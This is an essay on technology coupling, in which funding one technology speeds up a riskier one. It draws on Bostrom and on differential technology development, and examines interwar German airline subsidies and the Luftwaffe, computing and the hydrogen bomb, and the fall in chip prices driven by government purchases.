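# Historical cases where funding one technology accelerated a riskier one

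## What it means for two technologies to be coupled

Between the two world wars, several governments subsidised airlines, often through airmail contracts. The money helped aircraft makers develop airframes, engines and factories that were also suited to making bombers.

Funding for one technology has also brought forward a more dangerous one in computing, semiconductors, cryptography and biotechnology. These cases matter to anyone who funds research, because a project chosen for its benefits can still hasten the harm from a related technology. Funders of AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems do what their makers and users want, face the same problem because some of that research may also make the systems more powerful.

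In his 2014 book on the risks of advanced AI, *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "technology coupling" for two technologies with "a predictable timing relationship", where developing one has a robust tendency to lead to the other. Developing the first therefore tends to bring the second forward, though the tendency may be strong or weak. Bostrom's main example was the emulation of human brains in software, which he feared might first yield a cruder, brain-inspired kind of AI. He thought the strength of even this coupling was debatable.

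### Two kinds of coupling and three channels

Bostrom's definition covers two situations that leave a funder with different choices. In a precursor coupling, nobody can reach the wanted technology without first building the risky one. In a follow-on coupling, the risky technology comes afterwards, as what Bostrom calls "an obvious and irresistible application or subsequent step".

A precursor coupling is mostly an engineering dependence, so an engineer can look for one by asking what the wanted technology requires. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives harmless examples: telescopes need clear glass, and the telegraph needs electricity. People can sometimes see a dependence long in advance. Emanuel Swedenborg observed in 1714 that a heavier-than-air flying machine would need a motor with enough force for its weight. If the required step is itself dangerous, the funder has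 to accept it or give up the technology that needs it.

A follow-on coupling depends more on what people want. The bombers of the 1930s are an example. An airline can carry passengers without anyone designing a new bomber, but a company that has learned to build large, fast airliners is well placed to sell bombers to an air force. Governments have at least some time to act after the wanted technology arrives and before the risky one does. But a forecaster has to judge how tempting the next step will look to companies, armies or criminals, and can't do that from a list of technical requirements alone.

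Either way, something has to carry the link. Three channels account for most of the historical cases:

- Shared tools, including materials, methods and published results as well as machines. A DNA synthesiser that a laboratory buys for vaccine research can also make the genes of a pathogen.
- Shared talent. In 1932 the German army hired Wernher von Braun out of an amateur rocket club, and he went on to lead the development of the V-2 missile.
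- Shared markets. Video-game players bought the graphics chips whose later generations researchers used to train neural networks.

More than one channel can operate at once, and airliners and bombers plausibly shared all three. The distinction still matters because funders have more control over some channels than others. A funder can restrict access to a machine or ask a laboratory to hold back a method, but it has much less say over where trained engineers work ten years later and almost none over how a manufacturer reinvests its profits.

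### How coupling differs from dual use, spillover and general-purpose technology

Coupling involves two technologies, whereas dual use is a property of a single technology that serves both peaceful and harmful ends. For example, American planners hoped to use nuclear explosives for very large civil engineering works under Project Plowshare. In a coupling, the funded technology may be quite harmless in itself. An airliner that only ever carries passengers can still speed the development of a bomber, because the engineers who worked on it know how to design the next aircraft. This limits what safeguards on the funded product can achieve. Sandberg mentions permissive action links, coded locks introduced in the 1960s to reduce the risk of someone misusing a nuclear weapon. Such a lock works only on the device it is fitted to, so a lock on an airliner would not have stopped its designers from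 designing a bomber.

Spillover is a much broader idea than coupling. A spillover is a benefit of research to a field or organisation other than the one funded, and economists usually treat spillovers as a reason for governments to support research. Most are welcome, and many arise in unexpected places. Follow-on couplings work through spillovers, but a spillover is a coupling only if it reaches a particular technology, and does so reliably enough that developing the first technology is a good sign that the second will follow.

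General-purpose technologies, such as electricity or the computer, improve a great many other technologies at once. Sandberg considers their effects especially hard to predict because they mix good and bad consequences in complicated ways. A very general technology might also change the balance of risk less than the size of its effects suggests. Bostrom imagines a "universal accelerator" that speeds up everything, so that the same events happen in the same order with the same results, only sooner. Real general-purpose technologies have less uniform effects, and a computer chip may help some fields far more than others. To show a coupling, one has to identify the field that gained and explain why it gained more than the rest, because a claim like "computers help everyone, including weapons designers", although true, is far too vague to guide a funding decision.

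### Why couplings matter for policy

Couplings pose the greatest difficulty for a policy of influencing the order in which technologies arrive, now usually called differential technology development. Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* argued that governments probably cannot prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential from being developed everywhere, and that with some technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But governments can affect how fast technologies develop, and potentially in what order. Bostrom therefore recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

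Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, finds the argument too dismissive of bans. He points out that householders benefit from a lock even though it does not stop a determined burglar. He thinks public opposition to nuclear power plausibly stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology just by making them expensive to develop. This correction seems fair, and it supports the wider claim that policy can change when technologies are developed, even if it weakens the case for preferring acceleration to restraint.

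*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) develops the idea for governments and research funders. It divides risk-reducing technologies into three groups, illustrated here with examples from a chapter by Sandberg, one of the co-authors. Safety technologies modify the risky technology, as carbon capture does for a coal-fired power station. Defensive technologies leave it largely unchanged but reduce the damage, as seat belts and airbags do for cars. Substitutes, such as solar power, deliver the same benefit at less risk. For the policy to work, people must be able to anticipate a technology's effects and change its timing relative to other technologies. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible, and they present the approach as one perspective among several, to use alongside broader governance. A revised version, published in a journal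 in 2024, calls it "risk-sensitive innovation".

There is reasonable evidence that funding can make a technology arrive sooner. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each reached its goal probably a decade or more earlier than it would have been reached otherwise, though he calls them bad examples because each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget during an arms race. Solar power is closer to what an ordinary funder might attempt. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total volume shipped has doubled, so early purchases made later ones cheaper.

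Coupling can cancel the benefit of funding a defence. Suppose a defence would arrive in 2040 and the weapon it guards against in 2045, a lead of five years. If heavy funding brings the defence forward to 2035 and the weapon's date doesn't change, the lead doubles to ten years. But if the same laboratories and methods also bring the weapon forward to 2037, the lead shrinks to two years. In general, the lead grows by the number of years the defence is brought forward, minus the number of years the weapon is brought forward. With a follow-on coupling, the lead can therefore grow or shrink. With a precursor coupling, the defence can't have a lead because the risky technology always comes first, and extra funding only makes the risky technology arrive sooner.

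Bostrom also concluded that a funder who aims for the best of three technologies may end up with the worst because the two are coupled, when it could have had the second-best by aiming for that instead. Nielsen doubts that people can reliably sort technologies into safe and risky ones, but this problem would remain even if they could do so perfectly.

A coupling can affect when a technology arrives, in whose hands and in what circumstances. Some people think this matters little because every feasible technology arrives in the end. Bostrom calls a version of this view the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. Sandberg's example is Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator, which Babbage conceived in the 1820s and engineers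 had mostly built by 1991. Sandberg concedes that the conjecture is false if taken strictly, because there are far more possible machines than any civilisation has the resources to build, so he restricts it to significant capabilities. Even this version is a bold, unproven claim about the whole of history. Clancy, who writes about innovation, treats it as an open question whether a parallel civilisation would develop the same railways and computers or something alien to us. Even if the conjecture is true, and the bomber would have come without the airline subsidies, one can still ask how many years earlier it came because of them and whether anyone could have used those years to prepare.

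Acting in time is a separate difficulty. David Collingridge gave the best-known account of it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Control requires technical competence, administrative capacity and the ability to build political support as well as legal authority, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*. A coupling makes the early stage harder still, because the harm comes from a second technology that may not exist when the first is funded. Collingridge advised societies to keep several technical options open and to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could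 correct later. Genus and Stirling also read him as suggesting that the knowledge needed to avoid a big mistake may come from similar decisions, even when nobody has experience of the technology in question. Earlier couplings are one such class of decisions, which is the main practical reason for studying them.

### When a link counts as predictable

The word "predictable" in Bostrom's definition needs a test, because hindsight makes almost any sequence of inventions look inevitable. A reasonable test is whether there is a dated document from before the outcome that describes the link and how it would work, and that appeared early enough to change a funding decision.

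Requiring a date rules out memoirs, and requiring a mechanism rules out general unease, which is very common. Sandberg notes that speculative writers pointed out many consequences of aircraft, nuclear weapons and genetic engineering before any of them existed, so anyone looking for an alarming text about a technology will probably find one. The warning must also be early, because even a correct one is of little use to a funder once the factories are running.

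Sandberg describes a real link that would fail the test. In the 1960s Pyotr Ufimtsev, working in the Soviet Union, studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military or economic value, and the military censors saw no reason to stop its publication. American engineers translated his book and used it in the project to build a stealth bomber. The link ran through a published method, but nobody in this account saw where it led, including the people whose job was to look for military uses. Explicit forecasts can also be badly wrong. When Havelock Ellis asked Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, whether the weapon would make war more terrible, Maxim answered that it would make war impossible.

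Sandberg expects anticipation to work better when the risk follows from a defining feature of the technology, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly or under control. Nuclear weapons meet the first condition, since the gap in energy between chemical and nuclear reactions showed how destructive a bomb would be long before anyone built one. These conditions mostly concern the harms of a technology the forecaster is already considering. Foreseeing that a harmless technology will lead to a dangerous related one is probably harder, although small steps and slow spread should help there too.

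This test is better than asking whether a link seems obvious now, but it has weaknesses. A link may have been foreseeable even if no warning survives, because the warning may still be secret or nobody may have had a reason to write one. A single good warning does not show that forecasters were reliable unless historians also count the warnings about links that never appeared. If a funder heeds a warning and the risky technology does not arrive early, historians may never notice the case, so the surviving record probably contains too many ignored warnings and too few successful ones.

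With that in hand, one can put the same four questions to any historical case:

1. **What did the funder pay for?** The stated purpose matters, and so does the sum. A small grant for a single instrument and a subsidy for a whole industry are likely to have very different side effects.
2. **Through which channel did the link run?** Good evidence would be a machine, a method, a group of people or a set of customers that both technologies demonstrably shared. Without it, the two may only have a common cause, such as a war that raised spending on both.
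3. **Who warned, and when?** It also matters whether the people who controlled the money could have seen the warning, and whether they still had a decision to make.
4. **How large was the counterfactual acceleration?** This is the number of years by which the risky technology arrived earlier than it would have without the funding. No one can observe it directly, but there are clues. Several inventors reaching the same result independently, at about the same time, suggests that the conditions were already in place and that any one funder made little difference. Sandberg also describes "sleeping beauties", ideas such as the semaphore line that lay unused for a long time until someone invested in them, and there a single funder could matter a great deal. Defenders of a programme often say that somebody else would have done the work anyway. Bostrom remarks that scientists raise this argument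 against proposed cuts and almost never against proposed increases. If it is sound, it reduces the programme's share of the credit for the wanted technology as well as its share of the blame for the risky one.

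## Airline subsidies and bombers between the world wars

Germany's state-backed airline, Luft Hansa, helped the country prepare to build the Luftwaffe, the air force it announced in 1935. Officials and politicians had described this link years earlier, and governments argued over how to break it at a disarmament conference from 1932 to 1934. Their papers provide much of the evidence needed to answer the four questions about funder, channel, warning and acceleration, though acceleration can be estimated only roughly.

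### From the Versailles ban to Luft Hansa

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) forbade Germany to have an air force, and the Allies also restricted its civil aircraft. German firms could build no aircraft until 1922 and no large multi-engined ones until 1926, according to the Deutsches Museum. The manufacturer Junkers evaded the limits by building abroad. It opened a factory near Moscow in 1922, at the German government's request, to make military aircraft, and another in Sweden in 1925 to make large multi-engined aircraft.

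In May 1926 Germany reached an agreement in Paris with Belgium, Britain, France, Italy and Japan that ended the construction limits. The League of Nations (1926) printed the agreement with the German decrees that replaced those limits with narrower bans. Nobody in Germany could build or keep an aircraft with armour or with fittings for guns, bombs or bombsights, and military flying training remained illegal. An aircraft with the speed, rate of climb and other technical characteristics of a modern fighter needed a permit from the transport ministry. The decrees had no similar rule for bombers, so a large aeroplane with a long range and a heavy payload was legal as long as nobody equipped it to carry bombs.

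Enforcement was weak too. Factories and flying schools had to keep registers, but they sent the copies to the German transport ministry. That ministry was responsible not only for regulating and supervising aviation but also for developing it, according to Germany's entry in the League of Nations' *Collection of Replies to the Questionnaires* (1932). The Allies had commercial reasons to settle. A Reuter telegram in the New Zealand Times' *Air Services in Europe* (1926) mentioned reports that French aircraft would gain the right to fly over Germany. It added that Germany wanted the rules changed so that former air force officers could work in commercial aviation.

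Two airlines had merged to form Luft Hansa that January. According to *Adler und Kranich*, Budrass's (2016) history of the company, its founders expected most of its income to come from subsidies for the indefinite future, and it never came close to covering its costs before it stopped flying in 1945. The government justified the subsidies mainly by the loss of the air force. Without the military orders that kept aircraft makers in business in other countries, Germany would support its own by paying an airline to order civil aircraft. The state paid for each kilometre flown, at a rate that depended on the type of aeroplane. In 1931 German airlines flew 10.4 million kilometres and carried 99,000 passengers.

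The people who controlled this money had mixed motives. Budrass stresses national prestige, because many Germans hoped aviation would restore the country's standing after the war. But he also told DW, in *Why Lufthansa reduces its Nazi past to a sidenote* (2016), that the army and the aviation officials ultimately wanted a new air force, and that the airline was to give aircraft makers a guaranteed market. The army had wanted some of the airline's money for secret rearmament, but grudgingly gave it up because officials persuaded it that airline orders would give the factories practice in series production. At least some of the funders therefore saw the link between civil and military aviation as a benefit.

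### Warnings from 1922 to 1933

Four years before Luft Hansa existed, Brigadier-General P.R.C. Groves, who had represented Britain on aviation questions at Geneva, wanted Britain to use airline subsidies to prepare for a bombing war. In articles for *The Times* in March 1922, he popularised the theory of the "knock-out blow", in which thousands of bombers would win a war within days or weeks by attacking cities. According to *World police for world peace* (Holman, 2010), a history of British plans for an international air force, Groves proposed that the government subsidise civil aviation in peacetime so that the airlines could supply a huge bomber fleet in wartime, which would cost less than enlarging the Royal Air Force. He also saw that because Britain's airlines were few and weak beside their Continental rivals, Britain would still be open to attack by converted airliners if every country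 abolished its air force.

Britain did not build the reserve he wanted. In April 1932 it told the League of Nations that it had 924 civil aircraft on its register at the end of 1931, 35 of them used in regular air transport.

British officials also met the problem in arms control. An unsigned paper from about 1925, in the India Office's *Arms Traffic Convention* file, discusses whether a proposed treaty on the arms trade could treat civil and military aircraft differently. The writer thought no rules could do so worldwide, and that it was possible in Germany and the other defeated countries only because the Allies had the means to enforce the distinction there. The writer added that the French could still argue that without Article 198 of the Versailles treaty and some form of supervision, they could not stop Germany from raising an air force "disguised under the head of civil aviation".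 The file closes in April 1926, so the paper predates the Paris agreement. British officials had it, or could have had it, while the decision to drop the construction limits was still open.

France gave the fullest public warning in the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932), a paper on civil air transport that the French delegation submitted to the disarmament conference in Geneva on 14 April 1932. The paper made any limit on air forces conditional on measures to stop countries from using civil aircraft for war. The delegation argued that fitting weapons to a civil aircraft was enough to make it a military one. A country that accepted a limit would therefore fear its neighbour's airliners. The delegation also argued that air forces had to keep growing to avoid falling behind the progress of civil aviation. By this reasoning, a civil subsidy could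 speed up bomber programmes even if the subsidising country never converted an airliner, because its neighbours would expand their air forces in response.

Stanley Baldwin, the leader of Britain's Conservative Party, took up the point in the House of Commons on 10 November 1932. People remember the speech for the line that the bomber will always get through, but it also deals with airlines (transcribed in full by the history blog Airminded, 2007). Baldwin wanted to abolish the world's air forces if possible, but "in civil aviation you have your potential bombers". He asked the air powers to find out whether they could control civil aviation well enough to make disarmament feasible, and he was not hopeful. He said that nobody quite knew what "international control" meant and that nobody had investigated it.

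In February 1933, Anthony Eden told the Geneva conference on Britain's behalf that unregulated air development would end in tragedy and that governments could not abolish air forces without international control, according to *Regulation of Aviation* (1933), a short agency report in the Taranaki Daily News. The American delegate, Hugh Gibson, answered that such control was neither feasible nor desirable for the United States because of its geographical position.

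These documents meet the test of a dated warning, because all of them predate the announcement of the Luftwaffe, most name a mechanism, and the people they addressed still had decisions to make. But several of the people who gave the warnings were also campaigners. *The Shape of Things to Come* (2021), a chapter of the historian Waqar Zaidi's book on technology and internationalism, describes how internationalists used the convertibility of airliners to argue for control of all aviation, civil and military. Zaidi thinks their proposals reflected British enthusiasm for aviation and were not only a response to German aircraft or the fear of bombing. Holman puts more weight on that fear, combined with an older liberal faith in international law. On either account, campaigners had a reason to make conversion sound easier than it was.

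### The French remedy and why it failed

André Tardieu, the French war minister, had presented a plan when the conference opened in February 1932. It combined an international police force with the internationalisation of civil aviation, and the April memorandum worked out the civil half in three steps:

1. **Size limits on national aircraft.** Each country would forbid anyone to build, own or use aeroplanes above a certain empty weight, or airships above a certain volume. The delegation left the figures blank. It conceded that weight alone might be a poor guide to military usefulness and suggested engine power as an extra limit.
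2. **International ownership of anything larger.** Only new bodies called International Air Transport Unions could own bigger transport aircraft, and every country in Europe would belong to the same one. Member states would finance it with annual subsidies. International companies would fly the routes under its supervision, with managers and pilots from the different member states.
3. **A League right of requisition.** The League of Nations could take over the Unions' aircraft at any time, including for use against an aggressor. Member states would promise not to requisition or capture them.

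The plan dealt with the aircraft better than with the industry that built them. The Unions were to divide orders for new aircraft among the member states according to their industrial capacity, so German firms would have gone on designing and building large airliners, partly with French and British money. Aerodromes would also have stayed under national control, so in a crisis many of the aircraft would have been in the country most likely to seize them, with only a promise to prevent it.

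Holman describes several attempts by British writers to improve on the scheme over the next three years. In 1934 Philip Noel Baker, a specialist in international relations who had assisted the conference's president, proposed a League air force of about a thousand fighters, with bases in smaller countries so that no powerful government could seize them. He argued that it would need no bombers, because once countries had disbanded their air forces it would face only converted airliners, which fighters could easily beat. In 1935 Jonathan Griffin, an editor, published a plan for a single corporation, World Airways, that would own every aircraft and aerodrome in the world. Post offices would sell its shares to the public. Because the corporation could not insure its property against war, ordinary shareholders would have a financial interest in peace. As Holman describes them, neither plan would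 have taken the aircraft factories out of national hands.

No version came near adoption. Davies (2004), in *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34*, reports that Britain ignored the Tardieu Plan, and that isolationist opinion in Britain and the United States ruled out the security commitments France wanted in return for disarming. French sincerity was also open to some doubt. Louis Aubert, who helped devise the plan, privately called its central idea of common action against aggressors "unreal" and valued it as a tactic for winning over public opinion. Davies nevertheless concludes that France made larger concessions during the conference than any other power.

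In July 1932 the conference resolved to abolish all bombing from the air, but only if governments could agree on measures to make the ban effective, including an international regime for larger civil aircraft. In October the Spanish delegate, Madariaga (1932), told the conference's steering committee in *Report Submitted to the Bureau on the Question of Air Forces* that a sub-committee had drafted rules on civil aircraft, staff, subsidies and publicity. Supervision and the international regime, the parts that would have bound anyone, were still to come. Tying the bombing ban to controls on civil aviation was sound, but it let any government that disliked either one hold up both.

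Britain had objections to each. It wanted to keep the right to bomb for "police" purposes, an exemption that one historian Davies cites thought made its delegation a laughing stock. It also wanted to protect its airlines. In March 1933 Harold Balfour, a Conservative MP, asked whether the government's proposals would hold back commercial flying in the empire. Baldwin replied that control must not hamper the fullest development of aviation (Hansard, 1933). A body with real power over the size and ownership of airliners probably could not have met that condition.

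The conference also ran out of time. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, nine months after the French memorandum and before Eden spoke. Germany left the conference for good on 14 October 1933, and the other delegations adjourned it in June 1934.

### Airliners as bombers

Most of the public warnings concerned direct conversion, in which a government would take over its airliners and load them with bombs. In *Civil Aviation and Bombing*, Squadron Leader Burchall (1935) examined how well this would work. The article appeared in *The Spectator* in June 1935, three months after Germany revealed the Luftwaffe.

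He thought the airframes were suitable because a bomber needed the same heavy load, long range, high speed and high ceiling that an airline wanted. Airline pilots were a harder problem, because although they could find a target in bad weather as well as military pilots could, few had practised holding the perfectly steady height, speed and course that accurate bombing required. They would need a course of instruction. A converted machine would do badly against fighters, and using one as a fighter escort would be suicidal.

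The number of airliners also limited their value as a bomber force. Burchall guessed that Germany had about 300 modern airliners, though many observers put the figure much higher. People then regarded 1,500 military aircraft as the standard of parity between Britain, France and Germany. He still believed most of the airliners had real military value, and he pointed out that civil flying had given Germany many new aerodromes that bombers could use just as well, some of them near its western frontier.

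Germany did turn some airliners into bombers. In 1934 and 1935 Robert Knauss, a director of Luft Hansa, also commanded an auxiliary bomber wing made up of the airline's aircraft. The three-engined Junkers Ju 52, the airline's best-known aircraft, served mostly with the Luftwaffe, as Budrass notes. But the converted airliners were a stopgap. By 1936 Germany had prototypes of many of the aircraft it would use in the Battle of Britain four years later, according to the RAF Museum's *The Rise of the Luftwaffe*. The public forecast that airliners would be converted into bombers was therefore right for only a few years, and the bombers that did most of the damage in the Second World War were not old airliners.

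### Factories, pilots and managers

Shared industry and staff mattered for longer. The British paper of about 1925 comes closest to predicting this, because an air force "disguised" as civil aviation can include design offices, airfields and the people who know how to run them, as well as converted airliners.

The clearest case of shared talent is Erhard Milch, a director of Luft Hansa. In 1933 Hermann Göring made him state secretary of what became the air ministry, which built the Luftwaffe. Milch brought years of experience running a large fleet and dealing with aircraft manufacturers. The airline then served as a front for secret rearmament until 1935. Budrass argued in DW's *Lufthansa and the role of big business in the Holocaust* (2026) that civil aviation made a convenient cover because it was so lightly restricted.

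Germany trained some Luftwaffe pilots entirely outside civil aviation, at a secret base in the Soviet Union. This part of the air force depended much less on the airline, and Germany could probably have trained more pilots this way if it had needed to.

On the factory side, the usual evidence is a pair of twin-engined aircraft, the Junkers Ju 86 and the Heinkel He 111, developed from a joint specification of 1934. Luft Hansa wanted a fast airliner and the air ministry wanted a medium bomber, so each manufacturer was to produce one design that could do both jobs. Both aircraft flew in closely related civil and military versions, and the He 111 first saw combat in the Spanish Civil War. This is weaker evidence about subsidies than it appears, because the air ministry was already planning a bomber force by 1934, and the bomber requirement may have shaped the airliner more than the other way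 round. The specification shows that one design could serve both customers and that the civil version made good cover, but not that airline money produced a bomber the air ministry would otherwise have lacked.

American airmail suggests that the overlap between airliners and bombers did not depend entirely on military intent. The United States told the League of Nations in 1932 that it kept civil and military aviation strictly apart and did not ask whether civil aeroplanes had features of military value. Yet its mail contracts paid bonuses for night flying, radio equipment, passenger capacity and multiple engines. All of these are useful in a bomber, but a government that wants reliable long-distance air transport will tend to pay for them whatever its military aims.

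### How much earlier the Luftwaffe came

By 1935 the Luftwaffe had over 1,800 aircraft and 20,000 personnel, according to the RAF Museum. Even if it had absorbed all 300 airliners in Burchall's estimate, they would have made up about a sixth of its aircraft. Military orders after 1933 must account for most of the rest. Airline subsidies cannot explain the Luftwaffe's size, and they had little to do with Hitler's decision to build it.

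The subsidies probably help to explain how quickly the German air force grew. Germany could hardly have assembled such a large force in two years without working factories and experienced design teams. Between 1926 and 1933, manufacturers had no German air force to sell to, and Luft Hansa was the obvious alternative customer. Without it, more engineers would have left the industry and fewer firms would have been ready to expand.

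However, the aircraft industry would still have had work without the airline. Junkers had already built aircraft in the Soviet Union and Sweden. Throughout the Weimar Republic, the German state that Hitler's regime replaced, some people demanded that the government spend the airline's money directly on rearmament. Budrass finds that the subsidies did take some money away from arms towards the end of the republic. Some of the subsidies may therefore have delayed military work even as they kept the factories open. The treaty still banned an air force, which would have limited the army's spending, but the army had shown that it could evade the ban.

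On this evidence, it seems plausible that the subsidies sped up German bomber development by a year or two. A much larger effect would require Germany to have had no other way of keeping aircraft designers employed, and it had several. Nobody has measured the effect directly. Comparing the airline's subsidies with the military aviation budget for each year from 1926 to 1935 would give a better estimate than aircraft numbers do.

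A warning could have done little to sway German officials who already wanted an air force. The Allies had more reason to heed one, and their best opportunity was probably in 1926. They already limited the aircraft Germany could build, and keeping a size limit on airliners would have required only Allied agreement. By 1932 France was asking every country in Europe to accept such a limit and to hand over its larger airliners.

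## Weapons programmes, video games and the growth of computing power

Some of the officials who subsidised Luft Hansa wanted an air force as much as an airline. Computing also had funders like that, but others had no idea what they were helping to build. American nuclear weapons laboratories paid for fast computers to design hydrogen bombs. In the 1960s, missile and space programmes bought the first integrated circuits and made them cheap for everyone else. From the 1990s, video game players paid for chips that researchers later used to train neural networks, the kind of software behind today's most capable AI systems.

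### Computers and the hydrogen bomb

The US Army paid for ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic digital computer, because it needed artillery firing tables faster than people could calculate them. *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (Ruttan, 2006) lists its cost as $750,000. The war ended before the machine was ready, and its first job was to simulate a hydrogen bomb. According to *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), the mathematician John von Neumann arranged in 1945 for two scientists from Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the atomic bomb, to run the simulation, and the work continued into 1946. The starting data filled a million punched cards. Because ENIAC had so little memory, it punched its intermediate results onto more cards, which the operators fed back in.

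Bomb designers could not solve the equations for a nuclear explosion exactly, so they approximated the solution with a great deal of arithmetic. They divided the space inside the bomb into a grid of cells, calculated how conditions such as pressure and temperature in each cell would change over a very short time step, and repeated this until the explosion was over. With 50 divisions in each direction, a two-dimensional grid has 2,500 cells and a three-dimensional grid has 125,000. MacKenzie estimates that a program of the early 1960s did about 200 operations per cell on the two-dimensional grid, or half a million per step. A program of the late 1980s did about 20,000 per cell on the three-dimensional grid, or 2.5 billion per step, and doubling the number of divisions in each direction would have multiplied the work by eight. Designers could therefore use almost any increase in computer speed.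 They also came to rely more on simulation because the United States held fewer nuclear tests, down from about 40 a year in the 1960s to no more than 20 a year after 1971.

Computers helped develop the hydrogen bomb partly by exposing a bad design. The 1945 calculation modelled an early design, the "Super", but was too simplified to settle whether it would work. In 1950 the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett calculated by hand that it probably would not, and new runs on ENIAC supported their result. Edward Teller and Ulam proposed a different design in 1951, and the United States tested it in November 1952. Meanwhile, von Neumann had built a faster computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, with money from the Army, the Navy, the Atomic Energy Commission and the electronics company RCA. Its first major program was another hydrogen bomb simulation.

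Still, Ulam and Everett had found the flaw without an electronic computer, and American, Soviet and Chinese scientists all designed their first atomic bombs without one. Computers probably brought the first hydrogen bomb forward by a year or two at most. They made more difference to later weapons, which had to be lighter, smaller and safer as well as powerful.

Nuclear weapons work probably did more to advance computers than computers did to help build the first bomb. In the 1950s, government money accounted for about three-quarters of the computer field, according to the National Research Council's *The Organization of Federal Support* (1999). IBM built its 701 computer, which it called the Defense Calculator, partly because it expected the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore to buy at least one each. People also moved between the two fields. Cuthbert Hurd, who led IBM's Applied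 Science Department, had joined the company in 1949 from the Atomic Energy Commission's laboratory at Oak Ridge.

The money came from taxpayers, but manufacturers took much of the financial risk. In 1955 Livermore ordered a computer, LARC, from Remington Rand and insisted on transistors in place of vacuum tubes. The company had bid $2.85 million, but development cost $19 million, and it built only two of the machines. IBM offered Los Alamos a faster computer, Stretch, for less than it would cost to make. IBM sold eight, four of them for nuclear research and development, and lost money on them, but it reused many of the techniques in its very successful System/360 computers. Livermore took more of the risk with the Control Data 6600, the first supercomputer to succeed both technically and commercially. Control Data was short of money, so the laboratory bought one of the machines long before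 it worked.

MacKenzie nevertheless doubts that the laboratories had much lasting influence on how engineers designed supercomputers. He thinks their main effect was to make the speed of floating-point arithmetic, the kind scientists use, the standard measure of a fast computer. The laboratories had less influence over design details, partly because of secrecy. The designers of the STAR-100, which Livermore commissioned in the 1960s, were not allowed to see real weapons programs, so the laboratory gave them a declassified sample. The machine ran the sample seven times as fast as its predecessor, well above what the contract required. But it successfully ran only twelve of Livermore's several hundred weapons programs, because the real programs had many more points where the next step depended on an earlier result.

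The laboratories may even have slowed the development of highly parallel computers. In the 1960s the engineer Daniel Slotnick offered Livermore a machine called SOLOMON, with 1,024 simple processors that would all carry out the same operation at once on different data. Computer specialists at Livermore liked it, but the Atomic Energy Commission would not pay for its development and Slotnick's employer, Westinghouse, would not take the financial risk. Later the laboratories were reluctant to adopt very different machines, because they had checked their existing programs against nuclear tests and could not easily check new ones. MacKenzie thinks this caution helped push the industry towards gradual design changes. If he is right, weapons money sped up computing in general but slowed the parallel designs that later proved useful for AI.

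The question of who warned that computing would advance nuclear weapons hardly applies to the supercomputers, because they were bought for that purpose. IBM's proposal for Stretch listed suitability for "atomic energy computing problems" among its design criteria. The proposal is dated and describes a clear mechanism, but IBM wrote it to win an order. ENIAC is a slightly better test, because the Army had paid for it to calculate artillery tables. The few people who knew about its use for the hydrogen bomb calculation mostly supported it, and secrecy kept everyone else from objecting.

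### Missile guidance and the price of chips

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines transistors and their connections on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated a crude version in 1958. Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor worked out a practical way to manufacture one and applied for a patent in July 1959. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND paper on the government's role in microelectronics, reports that Kilby had no government funding but knew that the armed forces wanted smaller electronics. The Army, Navy and Air Force were each paying for a different approach, none of which was the integrated circuit. The Army alone spent $26 million on its approach between 1957 and 1963. The paper also quotes a 1977 MIT study that found that almost none of the major innovations in semiconductors had come directly from defence-sponsored projects.

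The government mattered much more as a customer. In 1962 NASA announced that it would use integrated circuits in the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer, and soon afterwards the Air Force chose them for the Minuteman II nuclear missile. Both took a technical risk that private firms had avoided. IBM, then the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company, decided not to use integrated circuits in System/360.

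The sales figures below come from Slomovic. Many of them go back to a 1971 study of the industry by the economist John Tilton, who also estimated the average prices.

| Year | Total chip sales ($ million) | Sales to US government ($ million) | Government share | Average price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | $31.60 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | $18.50 |
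| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | $8.33 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | $3.32 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | $2.33 |

In the first three years, the government bought $54 million of the $61 million worth of chips sold. Dividing sales by average price gives about 80,000 chips in 1962 and 134 million in 1968. Over that period, the price fell by roughly a quarter each time yearly output doubled. Not all of the drop was due to higher volume, since engineers were also improving the technology. The mix of products also changed, so the average prices are not strictly comparable.

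Making more chips lowered the cost of each one mainly because manufacturers learned to waste fewer. A factory made several hundred identical chips on one thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, and threw away the ones that did not work. Processing a wafer cost about the same however many of its chips worked, so raising the share of working chips from 10 to 20 per cent halved the processing cost of each one. Large orders gave engineers more wafers to learn from and spread the cost of design and equipment over more chips.

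Slomovic describes other ways the government helped. It paid high prices for the earliest chips, paid manufacturers while work was still in progress, and gave them detailed reports of what went wrong. It also wanted a second company to be able to supply each product, so the original manufacturer often had to share its methods with a rival. This sharing probably helped later users a lot, since it kept any one company from holding all the know-how.

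Private buyers soon took advantage of the lower prices. Scientific Data Systems, a new company, shipped a computer with integrated circuits in 1964, and IBM followed in 1969, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*. By 1967 private customers were buying more chips than the government was.

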